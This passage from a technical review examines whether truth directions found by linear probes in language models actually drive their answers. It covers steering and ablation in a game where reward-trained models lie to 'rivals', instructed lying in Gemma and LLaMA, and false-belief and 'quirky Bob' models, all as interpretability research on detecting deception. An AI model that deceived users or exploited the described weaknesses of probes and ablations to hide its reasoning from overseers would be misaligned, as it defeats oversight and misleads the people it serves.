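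In the reward-trained Gemma, the probe fitted on both contexts had a final-layer cosine of +0.53 with the ally-fitted probe, so it is not just that probe with its sign reversed, which would give a cosine of −1. It also can't work by adding up the prescribed answer and the user's role, because the bit equals the prescribed answer for allies and its opposite for rivals, and no weighted sum of the two produces that pattern.

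The comparison is confounded by the amount of training data. The probe fitted on both contexts had about 700 examples and the ally-fitted probe about 350, and Jayabahu did not compare them with equal amounts. The perfect scores show that a linear probe can read the bit, but not how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a similar improvement in a different setting. Its lie-detection probe was strongest, including on personas that contradict the facts, when the training data also contained questions that force the opposite answer. A version restricted to cities and translations did about as well, so the improvement did not come from the new questions' wider range of subjects.

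### Steering with both directions

Jayabahu steered at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. He expressed the size of each push as a fraction of the typical length of the activations at that layer. Every condition had 1,000 rival trials, and the main outcome was how often the model told a rival the truth when the true bit was 1.

The most informative runs used the instructed Gemma at layer 32. Before steering, this model told rivals the truth on 41.9% of the trials with a true bit of 1, so steering could raise or lower that rate. When the true bit was 0, it never told them the truth.

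Across the range of pushes, the rate of truthful answers varied from 0.161 to 0.929 for the ally-fitted direction, but only from 0.365 to 0.524 for the direction fitted on both contexts, which was the better truth readout. With pushes of about 0.69 times the typical activation length, going from the negative to the positive push raised the number of truthful answers out of 504 from 81 to 432 for the ally-fitted direction and from 185 to 264 for the better readout. At the largest positive push, the better readout's effect had mostly disappeared, and the rate was 0.431. A researcher who ranked the two directions by their effect on answers would choose the worse truth readout.

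The better readout has some effect, but this could come from its overlap with the ally-fitted direction (their cosine was 0.603 at this layer). In version C of the worked model, a truth direction with a cosine of 0.5 to the human-view direction moved the score half as far as the human-view direction did, entirely because of the overlap. At a push of 0.34, the better readout had 28% of the ally-fitted direction's effect on the rate, less than the overlap alone would suggest. This comparison is rough because rates need not change in proportion to the model's internal score.

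A positive push along the truth direction moves the activation towards "the bit is 1". If later layers read the bit from this direction and reversed it for a rival, the push should make the model answer 0 more often. Instead, the model answered 1 more often, up to the point where the effect faded. The push seems to have acted more on the answer than on the model's representation of the bit. Some information about the true bit may also reach the answer without being reversed, since this model sometimes tells rivals the truth.

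The reward-trained Gemma lied on every rival trial before steering. Steering along the better truth readout, with pushes of up to 1.35 times the typical activation length, made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. Pushes of comparable size along the ally-fitted direction did move answers.

The better readout did move answers in reward-trained Qwen2.5-14B, but only with a large push. At layer 32, a push of 1.09 times the typical activation length along the ally-fitted direction made every answer truthful when the true bit was 1, while the same size of push along the better readout had no effect. At 2.18 times the typical length, the better readout raised the rate of truthful answers in those cases to 0.569. Jayabahu did not push Gemma that hard, so Gemma's near-zero result may not hold for larger pushes. But a push more than twice as long as the activation it modifies is a poor guide to how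 the model normally works.

### How the results change with depth

Jayabahu repeated the comparison at five layers of the instructed Gemma. The last two columns below give the truthful rate under a positive push minus the truthful rate under an equally large negative push, again for trials with a true bit of 1. The push was 0.46 times the typical activation length at layer 24 and 0.34 times at layer 32. For layer 40, the table gives the largest differences at any push size.

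| Layer | Cosine of the two directions | Effect of the better readout | Effect of the ally-fitted direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.996 | About the same | About the same |
| 16 | 0.986 | About the same | About the same |
| 24 | 0.773 | 0.427 | 0.984 |
| 32 | 0.603 | 0.125 | 0.452 |
| 40 | 0.540 | At most 0.004 | At most 0.036 |

The two directions are almost identical in the early layers, so steering there can't show which one affects the answer more. At layers 24 and 32, where they differ, the ally-fitted direction has the larger effect. With larger pushes at layer 24, however, both directions control the answer completely, so a researcher who tried only strong steering would see no difference.

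Layer 40 breaks the pattern, since the directions are furthest apart there but neither moves the answers much. The letter code may be the reason. According to *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026), the effect of adding a direction depends largely on what it contributes through the model's output weights, which turn the last activation into scores for each token. A direction for "the answer is 1" should contribute little here, since the letter for 1 changes on every trial. By layer 40 of 42, the model may already have converted its answer into a letter, and changing the stored bit would then be too late to affect that letter. In an ordinary true-or-false experiment, the same word always expresses the answer, so an answer direction could keep its effect right up to the output.

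### A gap that can appear without a competing feature

The better readout may steer less for a reason unrelated to the answer path. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a whole family of directions, running from one that a good probe would use to the plain difference between class averages:

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\,\Delta\mu$$

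Here $\Delta\mu$ is the difference between the averages, $\Sigma_W$ describes how activations vary within each class, and $I$ is the identity matrix. With a small $\lambda$, the direction puts less weight on dimensions in which examples of the same class vary widely. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction approaches $\Delta\mu$. For a fair comparison, Sadeghi and Becker scaled every push so that it disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same amount.

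On TruthfulQA, probing worked best towards the small-$\lambda$ end in all three models tested, with AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.97. Steering worked best much closer to the difference between averages. The direction near the best probe shifted the model's preference for the true answer only 21% to 64% as much as the difference between averages did.

Marks and Tegmark had attributed a similar gap to the probe tilting away from other features. In Sadeghi and Becker's terms, the probe is a filter, and the difference between averages is the pattern that the property leaves in the activations. They show that, in the ideal case, multiplying the best linear filter by the activations' overall covariance gives exactly this pattern, so the filter and the pattern can point in very different directions even if there is only one feature of interest.

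Jayabahu's probes are also filters, fitted with logistic regression. The probe fitted on both contexts has to cancel the prescribed answer, because that answer varies independently of the bit in the combined data. Fitting on the ally context alone does not require this. The better readout could therefore steer answers less because of how it was fitted, even if the model does use the bit.

TruthfulQA is an imperfect demonstration of this because it contains popular misconceptions, so a human view could be competing with the truth there too. But Sadeghi and Becker found the same separation for the sentiment of customer reviews, where there is no obvious competitor. Their explanation weakens the inference that the truth feature lies off the answer path, although the output-based test would still favour the worse readout. Rerunning the game with the difference between averages over the balanced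 data as the steering direction would help separate the explanations. That direction should steer much better than the probe if fitting is the problem, but no better if later layers do not use the bit, except through any overlap with the answer.

### A copied bit and a failed ablation

The system prompt states the bit, so a probe that recovers it may just be reading a copy of the input. Jayabahu calls this the most important limitation of the result. By contrast, a prompt asking about goldfish memory would not state the language model's view.

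He addressed this with a version in which the model has to infer the bit. The prompt might give the lengths of two queues and define the bit as 1 if the first is shorter. Other trials reverse the rule, so the model needs both the numbers and the rule. On an instructed Gemma, a probe fitted on both contexts did no better than chance through layer 16 and reached 1.000 by layer 24. A stated bit could be read by layer 4, and the delay for inferred bits is evidence against simple copying. However, the truth direction from the stated-bit game did not transfer reliably, and its AUROC on inferred bits fell to 0.282 on the reward-trained Gemma.

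The inferred-bit game also provides little support for the steering result. On Gemma, the truthful rate for a true bit of 1 varied by only 0.077 across all pushes along the ally-fitted direction and by 0.021 along the better readout. The surviving records don't show whether Jayabahu steered the instructed or the reward-trained model in these runs. Three attempts at reward training all failed to produce a model that told allies the truth about an inferred bit and lied about it to rivals.

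Another weakness of the steering method is that it adds the same push on every trial. A push towards "1" makes answers more truthful when the bit is 1 and less truthful when it is 0. The ally-fitted direction had this effect in the inferred-bit game, where both rates had room to change. A bias towards one answer would produce this pattern, but so could a truth feature that the model uses. Jayabahu also tried small pushes along the better readout with the sign chosen to match the true bit. The results were identical to those with a fixed sign, but the design nearly guaranteed that. When the bit was 1, the two interventions were the same, and when it was 0, no push in either version produced a truthful answer.

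Ablation tests were inconclusive. Jayabahu removed the better readout's direction from the reward-trained Gemma at layer 32 and found no change in its answers to allies. But a new probe could still read the bit perfectly, so the ablation had not removed the information. He then removed up to eight directions at a time. At layer 32, the new probe's AUROC fell to about 0.60, still slightly above the roughly 0.58 that probes reached with shuffled labels. At layer 24, it never fell below 0.91. The model still told allies the truth on at least 99.8% of trials in every case. Jayabahu treats this null result as void because the model may have been using whatever information was left.

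Copying whole activations from ally runs into rival runs had a much larger effect. In the middle of the network, it flipped at least 95% of answers in the Gemma and Qwen models that followed the rules perfectly. These models clearly use something at that position, but the copy replaces the user's role, the prescribed answer and everything else at once.

All of this comes from a single-author preprint about one game with single-letter answers. Jayabahu has released the code and summary results but not the trained weights, the fitted probes or the raw activations. He also did not keep a record of the exact training examples for the saved directions used in steering. Other researchers could rebuild the experiment but not recheck the original runs in detail.

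### How far a rival's answer resembles a human view

As in the worked model, two variables in the game agree on the data used to fit the probe but disagree elsewhere, and the model's answers follow only one of them. This is the part of the worked model that matters most for the test. A researcher who fitted a truth direction to ally trials and then checked it by steering could easily accept a direction whose truth readout is reversed on rival trials.

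But the model is closer to a liar than to something that simulates people, because the prescribed answer comes from a rule about whom to deceive. The rival does not think that the flag is 0, and the model does not have to represent what anyone thinks about it.

The prescribed answer also depends on the truth in every trial. To tell a rival the opposite of the bit, the model has to use the bit, so the truth must affect the answer at some earlier point. The game has nothing like the argument's central case, in which people believe the same thing whatever the facts are and changing the truth feature would not change the answer at any layer. It resembles the visible cases in version B, where the truth feature determines the human view and only later loses its influence, except that here the model reverses the bit for rivals.

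Earlier work on instructed lying suggests this order of events. *Localizing Lying in Llama* (Campbell, Ren and Guo, 2023) describes an experiment in which LLaMA-2-70b-chat was told to answer simple true-or-false questions incorrectly. The researchers fitted truth probes to individual attention heads on honest prompts and tested them on lying prompts. In the early and middle layers, many probes transferred well, some with about 90% accuracy. After about layer 23, many became much less accurate, some falling to 10%, and the directions fitted to honest and lying prompts became nearly opposite. The paper suggests that the model first estimates whether the statement is true and then negates the result around layers 19 to 23. When the researchers copied attention-head activations from honest runs into those layers, the lying model's accuracy rose from 2% to 63%.

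The worked model's second prediction was that in disagreement cases the truth direction stays readable but moves answers less than the human-view direction. Jayabahu's results support an analogous claim in the instructed Gemma at layers 24 and 32, with the prescribed answer in place of the human view. The support is modest because the steering runs used the ambiguous ally-fitted direction instead of one fitted to the prescribed answer on balanced data, and because the difference between filters and patterns could explain at least part of the gap.

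The third prediction, that the truth direction's effect fades after the layer where the human view forms, remains undecided. The better readout's effect does shrink from layer 24 to layer 40, but so does the ally-fitted direction's, and the pushes differed in size between layers. The game also cannot show whether the competing view forms before the answer feature, because the prescribed answer and the model's own answer are always the same in a model that follows the rules perfectly.

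## Ablation experiments in which readable truth does not drive the answer

Ablation tests more directly than steering whether a model needs a feature, because it removes something the model already had, while steering may add something that wasn't there. In the ally and rival game, the ablations were inconclusive because the bit stayed readable afterwards. Two other studies from 2026 removed what a truth probe reads and reported that few or none of the model's answers changed. This roughly matches the worked model's second prediction for disagreement cases, provided that the ablation could have changed the answers at all.

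### Splitting a truth probe into smaller features

Tiwari and colleagues prompted Gemma-2-9B to answer incorrectly about statements on cities, Spanish words, inventors, animals, chemical symbols and general facts. At layer 20, a truth direction that other researchers had designed to work on both plain and negated statements still separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

They then used a sparse autoencoder to break this direction into parts. It rebuilds an activation $h$ from features that each have a strength $f_i$, usually zero, and a fixed direction $d_i$:

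$$h \approx \sum_i f_i\, d_i$$

The autoencoder is trained to reconstruct the activation closely while using few features at a time, in the hope that each feature will correspond to one recognisable property. The autoencoder for this layer has 16,384 features for an activation of 3,584 numbers.

If $w$ is the probe's direction, the probe's score is approximately the sum of $f_i\,(w \cdot d_i)$. Tiwari and colleagues therefore ranked the features by the size of $w \cdot d_i$, which measures how strongly the probe responds to each one. They also ranked the features by how much a tiny change in each one would shift the model's balance between answering "True" and "False".

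Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both rankings, though this is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance. The researchers compared these shared features with an equal number of probe-only features, which ranked high for the probe but not for the output, and an equal number of random features. To ablate a feature, they subtracted $f_i\, d_i$ from the activation.

Removing 16 shared features changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing probe-only features changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. But the probe's reading moved about five times as far when the probe-only features were removed as when the shared features were.

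The method itself produces part of the gap between shared and probe-only features. A feature counts as shared only if a small change to it moves the "True" or "False" score, and the ablation then measures whether that score changes sign. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12.2% versus 8.5%. A truth feature that the model didn't use to produce its answer would have no effect on the score, so this procedure would class it as probe-only, but nobody checked what the probe-only features track.

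Removing the whole truth direction from Gemma changed 18.1% of its answers, and the shared features account for about two-thirds of that effect. Gemma is therefore not an example of version A, in which ablating the truth direction changes nothing.

In a run on 800 statements, removing 16 shared features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 from "False" to "True". Accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%, so 74 of the 90 changes must have made a correct answer wrong and 16 must have made a wrong answer correct. The imbalance in direction arose partly because the model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, but its "True" answers also changed at a higher rate (12%, compared with 4% of its "False" answers).

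Tiwari and colleagues suggest that the shared features carry evidence that a statement is true, so removing them pushes the answer towards "False". But if the model was following its instructions by looking up the truth and reversing it, removing that evidence should have made "True" more likely. The result looks more like the loss of a general tendency to answer "True", which would make the shared features closer to an answer feature than to a truth feature.

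### Removing a false word from Minerva

The other study, *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (Davide and Collovà, 2026), tested Minerva-7B, a model trained on equal amounts of Italian and English text. The study presented a falsehood about each of 25 facts in five ways. One way was to take the falsehood for granted and ask about something else, as in "how many inhabitants does London, capital of France, have?" Minerva went along with 18 of the 25 falsehoods in this form. When the prompt asserted the falsehood and then asked for the truth, the model got only one to four facts wrong, depending on the wording.

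To check whether the correct word was present inside the model when it made these errors, Davide and Collovà used a Jacobian lens. A simpler tool, the logit lens, takes an activation from the middle of the network and applies the model's output weights to it, as if the network ended there. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The Jacobian lens also allows for the layers still to come, using a matrix $J_\ell$ that estimates how a small change at layer $\ell$ would alter the final activation. If $W_U[t]$ holds the output weights for token $t$, the lens gives that token a direction $v_{\ell,t}$ and a score $z_{\ell,t}$:

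$$v_{\ell,t} = J_\ell^\top\, W_U[t], \qquad z_{\ell,t} = v_{\ell,t}^\top h$$

Davide and Collovà call the truth "suppressed" if the model states the falsehood while the true token ranks among the top ten, out of 51,200, somewhere in layers 19 to 29. Of the model's 29 errors, 25 met this definition. The definition requires only a high rank, so a truth can count as suppressed even if the model did not know better. For example, a prompt that mentions France could bring "Paris" into the top ten by association, even if nothing in the network has marked the premise as false.

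The researchers then removed one direction at a time from layers 19 to 29 and let the model answer the 25 prompts again.

| Direction removed | Answers that changed | Answers corrected |
|---|---|---|
| False token | 22 | 11 |
| True token | 12 | 0 |
| Random | 7 | 0 |
| Unrelated token | 3 | 0 |
| Truth probe | 3 | 0 |

Two people judged the answers for the false-token and random directions without knowing which was which. Removing the false-token direction also made three answers worse.

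Removing a token's direction mostly stops the model from producing that token. Davide and Collovà confirmed this on 116 prompts that Minerva had answered correctly. Removing the true token's direction eliminated the true word from 99 of the answers, leaving sentences such as "The Mona Lisa was painted by an Italian artist named Italian painter". So when the false word is unavailable, the model has to produce another word, and the true one is often the next candidate. The successful ablation acts on the wording of the answer, close to the output, where large effects are easiest to get.

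The zero in the table for the truth probe is harder to interpret than it looks. Davide and Collovà fitted the probe to 640 prompts about other facts to distinguish false premises from true ones. It reached 77% accuracy at layer 10 but only about 61% in the layers where they did the ablation, so there was less information there to remove.

More basically, this ablation could hardly have corrected an answer even if Minerva used the direction. The probe detects that a premise is false. A model that relied on this signal would become more likely to accept falsehoods without it, and on these 25 prompts the model had already accepted them. To find out whether the signal matters, the researchers could have strengthened it on these prompts. They could also have removed it on the 96 misleading prompts that Minerva had answered correctly, to see whether the model began to accept those falsehoods. They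 made that kind of check for the true token but report none for the probe. They conclude that a readable truth signal need not control what a model says, which may be correct, but the failure to correct any of the 25 answers adds little support.

### How an ablation can miss a feature that the model uses

An ablation can also fail because the network holds the same information in more than one place. Suppose that it stores $t$ twice, along two perpendicular directions of length one:

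$$a = t\,e_1 + t\,e_2$$

The score is the sum of the two components, $2t$, so the model's answers depend only on the truth. A probe along $e_1$ classifies every statement correctly. Removing $e_1$ reduces the score to $t$, which has the same sign, so no answer changes. A researcher who counted changed answers would wrongly conclude that this honest model does not use its truth feature.

Fabien Roger found twenty perpendicular truth directions, and removing the first hardly reduced accuracy, which suggests that ablating one direction can leave most of the information in place. In *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, he concluded that contrast-consistent search is a poor way to choose a direction for ablation, and he thought logistic regression left about as much information behind. Davide and Collovà used logistic regression, so their ablation might have left most of the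 information in place even at layer 10.

If these directions are effectively one feature, as Burns suggested, ablation becomes harder, because directions that agree on every statement can most easily replace each other when one is removed.

Ablating along the difference between the average true and average false activations did reduce Roger's probes to chance accuracy. In the example above, this direction is $e_1 + e_2$, and removing it brings the score to zero. But if people are right about every statement in the data, this direction also includes the human view, as it did in the worked model. A change in answers after the ablation could then be due to either feature.

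To remove leftover copies, *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) fits a linear probe, removes every direction the probe uses, and repeats this on what remains until no probe does meaningfully better than always guessing the most common label. The paper applies this method to BERT, an early language model that predicts words from the surrounding text, and measures how often BERT still predicts the right word.

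The experiments also included two controls. One removed the same number of random directions. The other gave the network the correct labels for the erased property and retrained its final stage. If performance recovered, losing that property was enough to explain the damage; otherwise, the ablation had also removed something else.

BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly before any removal. The table gives results for five grammatical and other properties of the text.

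| Property | Probe accuracy | Always guessing the commonest label | Directions removed | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relations | 76.0% | 11.4% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Detailed parts of speech | 89.5% | 13.2% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Broad parts of speech | 92.3% | 31.8% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names of people, places and so on | 93.5% | 86.1% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
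| Where a phrase starts | 85.1% | 59.3% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe detected the starts of phrases fairly accurately, yet removing that information slightly improved BERT's word predictions. Across all the properties tested, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much removing a property worsened those predictions.

Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, in which case they had erased only a leftover copy. In these runs, BERT could also see the word it was predicting. When they hid that word, removing information about where phrases start reduced accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for random directions. Whether BERT appears to use phrase boundaries therefore depends somewhat on the task.

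Thorough removal can damage more than the target property, as the row for grammatical relations shows. Removing 738 of the 768 dimensions in BERT's activations leaves very little, and random removal does almost as much damage. Truth, like the start of a phrase, has only two labels and might need far fewer directions. But the control that restores the labels would not work well on uncontroversial statements, because labels for what is true would also be labels for what people believe. Performance could therefore recover even if the ablation had erased the human view.

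A sparse autoencoder can also lose information. Tiwari and colleagues applied their method to a probe that detects code written to cheat on visible tests. The autoencoder's reconstruction preserved only 26% of the probe's signal. Removing the 50 most important features changed 32.7% of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction, but only 2.1% on the model's actual activations.

Removing more features can change fewer answers, because features can push in opposite directions. In the Gemma experiment, the share of changed answers rose to 31% when the researchers removed 96 shared features, then fell to 10% when they removed all 126. Later layers can also compensate for the removed features, so even a complete ablation at one layer may leave the answer unchanged.

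### A direction that passes one test and fails another

The choice of intervention alone can decide the result. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) gave models stories that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer, and asked yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. Across eight models, a probe recovered the answer that the story supports at least 96.9% of the time, but the models gave that answer on only 35% to 52.5% of the questions.

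Ding and Zhang found a direction in Qwen2.5-7B that distinguishes a question from its counterpart with cause and effect swapped. They removed it at layer 27, near the end of the network, on 30 pairs of ordinary questions. This eliminated 96% of the difference between the model's next-word probabilities for the two questions in a pair, while removing a random direction had almost no effect. By that measure, the model uses the direction, but changing the activation's component along it changed answer accuracy by at most 2.5 percentage points.

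They next took 42 questions that the model had answered wrongly and replaced the whole activation at layer 27 with one from a matching commonsense question. This corrected 57% of the answers. Pushing along a single direction may have failed because the model spreads the relevant information over many directions. But copying an activation so close to the output would also transfer the other question's answer, regardless of what the model knew about causes. Neither result is therefore strong evidence about whether the model uses the information.

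### How a patch can succeed on a direction that the network ignores

Interventions can also make the opposite error. In the worked model, patching along a combination of two directions succeeded, although patching along either one alone did nothing. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* derives this effect from the formula for patching, and a network with three hidden numbers is enough to reproduce it.

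Suppose the network turns an input $x$ into the hidden numbers $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is twice the second number plus the third. The second number is always zero, so the output, $x$, comes entirely from the third. The first number also equals $x$, but the output does not depend on it.

We run the network on $x = 1$ and save the hidden numbers $(1, 0, 1)$. We then run it on $x = -1$, which gives $(-1, 0, -1)$, and copy over the component along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$. The saved run has a component of $1/\sqrt{2}$ and the new run has $-1/\sqrt{2}$, so the patch adds $\sqrt{2}\,v = (1, 1, 0)$:

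$$(-1, 0, -1) + (1, 1, 0) = (0, 1, -1)$$

The output is now $2 \times 1 - 1 = 1$, which is what the network produces for $x = 1$. Copying the third number, which the network really uses, gives the same output, so someone who looked only at the output could not tell the two directions apart.

Ablation doesn't separate them either. If $x$ averages zero over the inputs, setting the component along $v$ to its average changes the hidden numbers for $x = -1$ to $(-0.5, 0.5, -1)$ and the output to zero. Setting the third number to its average also makes the output zero. Dropping the part of $v$ that the output weights ignore and patching along the rest does separate them. Only the second number is left, and it is zero in both runs, so the patch has no effect.

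This network can also be described using two quantities, the first number plus the second and the first minus the second, which both equal $x$. In the output, one is subtracted from the other, so they cancel. On this description, the network does carry $x$ along the patched direction, and the patch works by stopping the two quantities from cancelling. The paper considers this possible but implausible as a general account, because nearly every feed-forward layer between two parts that communicate would then contain such a cancelling pair.

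The effect also appears in a real language model that must complete sentences with the correct one of two names. The paper searched for a direction that changed the answer and found one in a feed-forward layer. Patching this direction made the layer appear to store the order of the names, even though earlier work had shown that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. The paper describes the residual stream as less prone to the illusion and recommends gathering further evidence about how the network produces and reads the feature.

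In the worked model, the truth feature was the part of the patched direction that had no effect on the answer. So if a truth direction passes the output-based test only after a search for directions that change the answer, the result does little to rebut the argument that the truth feature does not affect the answer.

### A steering test that failed its own check

A missing effect is more informative if the same intervention is also tried where it ought to work. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) did this in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, a study of models that write out their reasoning before answering. On a set of artificial puzzles, they examined Qwen3.5-4B's activations just before it first named a wrong candidate. A probe could identify the name about to appear 96.6% of the time, while a separate probe for the eventual answer scored 22.1%, against a chance level of 18.6%. The pattern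 is not general, because for another model on multiple-choice exam questions, the final answer was easier to decode than the name about to appear.

Han and colleagues tested whether the variable the probe reads controls what the model writes. They pushed the activation at layer 20, by 0.4 times its length, in the direction that would most increase the probe's preference for a different candidate. They had decided beforehand that the test would count only if the same push, applied where the model gives its final answer, could change that answer. The push there changed none of 400 answers, so the test did not meet their condition.

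The intervention altered the next word in 20 of 400 cases at the earlier positions, so it did reach the network. Without the check, those 20 cases might have looked like evidence that the readable candidate only slightly influences the text. Han and colleagues instead declared the test uninterpretable and drew no conclusion about whether the model uses the candidate.

In an exploratory test, they also replaced the whole activation with one taken just before the model named another candidate. The model then wrote that other name in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. As they point out, this was nearly guaranteed, because an activation just before a name must contain whatever the model needs to write it. The final answer changed in 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% with no intervention. They don't treat this as proof that the final answer is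 independent of the swapped activation, because they had not decided in advance how small an effect would count as none.

### Other reasons why a probe and an answer disagree

When a probe is right and the model's answer is wrong, the model is not necessarily withholding the truth. *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023) compared the accuracy of probes and answers on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, which are very weak by current standards. On CREAK, a collection of factual claims written by crowdworkers, GPT-J's answers were 50.4% accurate and the probe was 71.0% accurate. On yes-or-no questions from web searches, the figures were 61.8% and 62.5%.

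Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements by how confident the probe and the model were. They called a case "deception" when the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong, without implying that the model intended to mislead. Such cases were common only on CREAK, where the probe also made many errors. In many of the other disagreements, the model was confidently wrong while the probe was unsure. Sometimes the probe and the model did better on different questions. On science exam questions, combining GPT-J's answers with the probe raised accuracy from 88.6% with the probe alone to 90.5%, so the answers contained information that the probe lacked.

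The probes were also trained on many labelled examples, whereas the models answered without any. After Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on similar questions, its answers were more accurate than the probe's on two of the three datasets, by 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points. A probe's higher score may therefore reflect what it learned in training more than truth that the model represents but does not output.

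If a model has a truth feature but answers as people would, it should produce confident disagreements between that feature and its answers on questions that people get wrong. Liu and colleagues did not separate those questions from the rest. Their explanation fits Ding and Zhang's results less well, because Qwen2.5-7B was usually confident when it gave the wrong answer about a story.

None of the models in these ablation and patching experiments has been shown to simulate people. Gemma was instructed to answer incorrectly and did so with limited success. Minerva's answers agreed with claims in the prompt, which does not require representing what the user believes. None of the studies fitted a direction to people's opinions and compared its effect with that of a truth direction.

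Ding and Zhang's stories come closest, because the models' wrong answers coincide with common sense. But when a model denies that smoking prevents lung cancer, its answer agrees with both popular opinion and real-world facts. The answer is wrong only within the story, so the experiment cannot show whether a human view or the model's own knowledge has overridden the story. The form of the question also had a large effect. Qwen2.5-7B scored 26.3% when asked directly whether one thing caused another, and 98.8% when choosing between two arrows labelled A and B. The information can evidently reach the answer, and the difficulty may lie in turning it into a "yes" or a "no".

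## Models that answer with someone else's beliefs

The human-simulation argument depends on a model representing what somebody believes separately from the facts, and then answering from that belief. Some experiments come close to this by giving the model a particular person whose beliefs differ from the facts, such as a character in a story, an unreliable answerer called Bob, a mistaken user or a historical figure.

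### A barista who misses a change of milk

*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (Zhu, Zhang and Wang, 2024) used short stories from the BigToM collection. In one story, a barista named Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk for a customer, and a coworker replaces it with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version of the story but not in the other.

Zhu and colleagues followed each story with a statement about the milk and gave the statement two labels. The oracle label records whether the statement is true in the story, and the protagonist label records whether Noor would think it is true. For "The milk pitcher contains almond milk", the oracle label is always "true", but the protagonist label is "true" only if Noor saw the swap. The four combinations of labels are equally common, so a probe can't predict Noor's belief from the facts alone. No weighted sum of two separate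 signals, one for the facts and one for whether Noor was watching, gives her belief either, so a linear probe can succeed only if the network has already combined them.

The researchers fitted probes to each attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct. The best probe for the facts was 97.8% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing. Most probes for the character's belief did no better than guessing, but a group in the middle layers did better, with the best reaching 78.3%. So Mistral represents the character's belief separately from the facts, though less clearly.

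The best heads for the character's belief were in layer 10, and nearly all of the best heads for the facts were in layers 13 and 14. The worked model's prediction about layers relies on the assumption that a network computes the facts first. These results don't support that assumption, although peak accuracy doesn't show where a network first computes something.

Zhu and colleagues then asked two-option questions about what the characters believe and steered the most accurate heads while the model answered. The table gives the share of correct answers for Mistral and for a DeepSeek model of the same size.

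| Direction of the push | Mistral, character saw the change | Mistral, character missed it | DeepSeek, character saw the change | DeepSeek, character missed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.33 | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Random | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.72 | 0.49 |
| Towards "the character believes this" | 0.96 | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Away from "this is true" | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.46 |
| Towards "the character believes this, but it is false" | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.74 |

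Without steering, Mistral usually answered with the facts even when the character had missed the change, which is why it scored below chance. Its answers depended on the facts, while the character's belief was readable but seemed not to affect them. An output-based test would have kept the truth direction and discarded the character's belief, since pushing along the belief direction had no more effect than a random push. The argument concerns the reverse case, where the test discards the truth feature because it selects whichever variable the answers follow.

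The comparison isn't fair, though, because the probes for the facts were far more accurate and the two directions came from different sets of heads. The weaker effect of the belief direction may therefore reflect a poor estimate of it. In DeepSeek, neither direction had much effect alone.

Only the last direction in the table clearly helped both models when the character had missed the change. It may work more like a switch between two perspectives than like a belief, because it helped when the perspectives differed and hurt when they agreed. The share of stories that the model got right in both versions rose from 31% to 58% in Mistral, but only from 37% to 38% in DeepSeek.

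Some of Mistral's original errors were also only partly wrong. In one story, a cat crushes a bag of tomatoes without the cook, Juan, noticing. Mistral chose the letter for "crushed and unsuitable" but wrote beside it that Juan believes the tomatoes are ripe and perfect. Steering corrected the letter. In answers like this one, the model had already stated the character's belief before steering, but the scoring did not count it.

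### Looking up a belief when a question asks for it

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how Llama-3-70B finds a character's belief. In their stories, two people in a restaurant each fill a container with a drink. The model might be asked what the first person believes is in the second person's container, and the right answer is "unknown" if neither could see the other.

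According to Prakash and colleagues, the model marks each person, container and drink as the first or second of its kind. At the word for each drink, the model also stores the markers of the corresponding person and container. When the question names a person and a container, the model matches them against these stored markers, retrieves the marker of the right drink, and uses it to fetch the word for that drink.

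They tested this by copying activations at the last token from one story into another. In their example, the original story's answer was "coffee" and the other story's answer was "tea". Copying the activation after layer 56 changed the answer to "tea" in all 80 cases, as copying the answer itself would. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", the answer to neither story, because the copied marker pointed to the first drink, which was beer in the original story. An answer feature could not have produced this result, so the experiment avoids the main weakness of copying whole activations near the output.

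This poses a problem for the worked model, which assumed that the network stores a finished human view. A network could instead store the parts and compute a person's belief from them only when the task requires it. A researcher looking for a human-simulation feature in earlier layers, or at earlier tokens, might then find none.

When the story is changed so that one person can watch the other, the model uses another marker to add the watched person's actions to the observer's beliefs. The observer's belief then depends on the facts, as the human view does in the visible cases of version B.

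But an unaware person in these stories has no belief about the other drink, rather than a false belief. In both studies, the question is also about what somebody believes, so reporting that belief is the truthful answer. The human simulator in the SmartVault instead reports a human's belief about the diamond when the question is about the diamond itself.

### Models that make mistakes only for Bob

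In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight open models, with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters, separately on each of twelve sets of two-choice questions. This produced 96 "quirky" models. Each should answer correctly when the prompt contains the name Alice and make a systematic mistake when it contains Bob.

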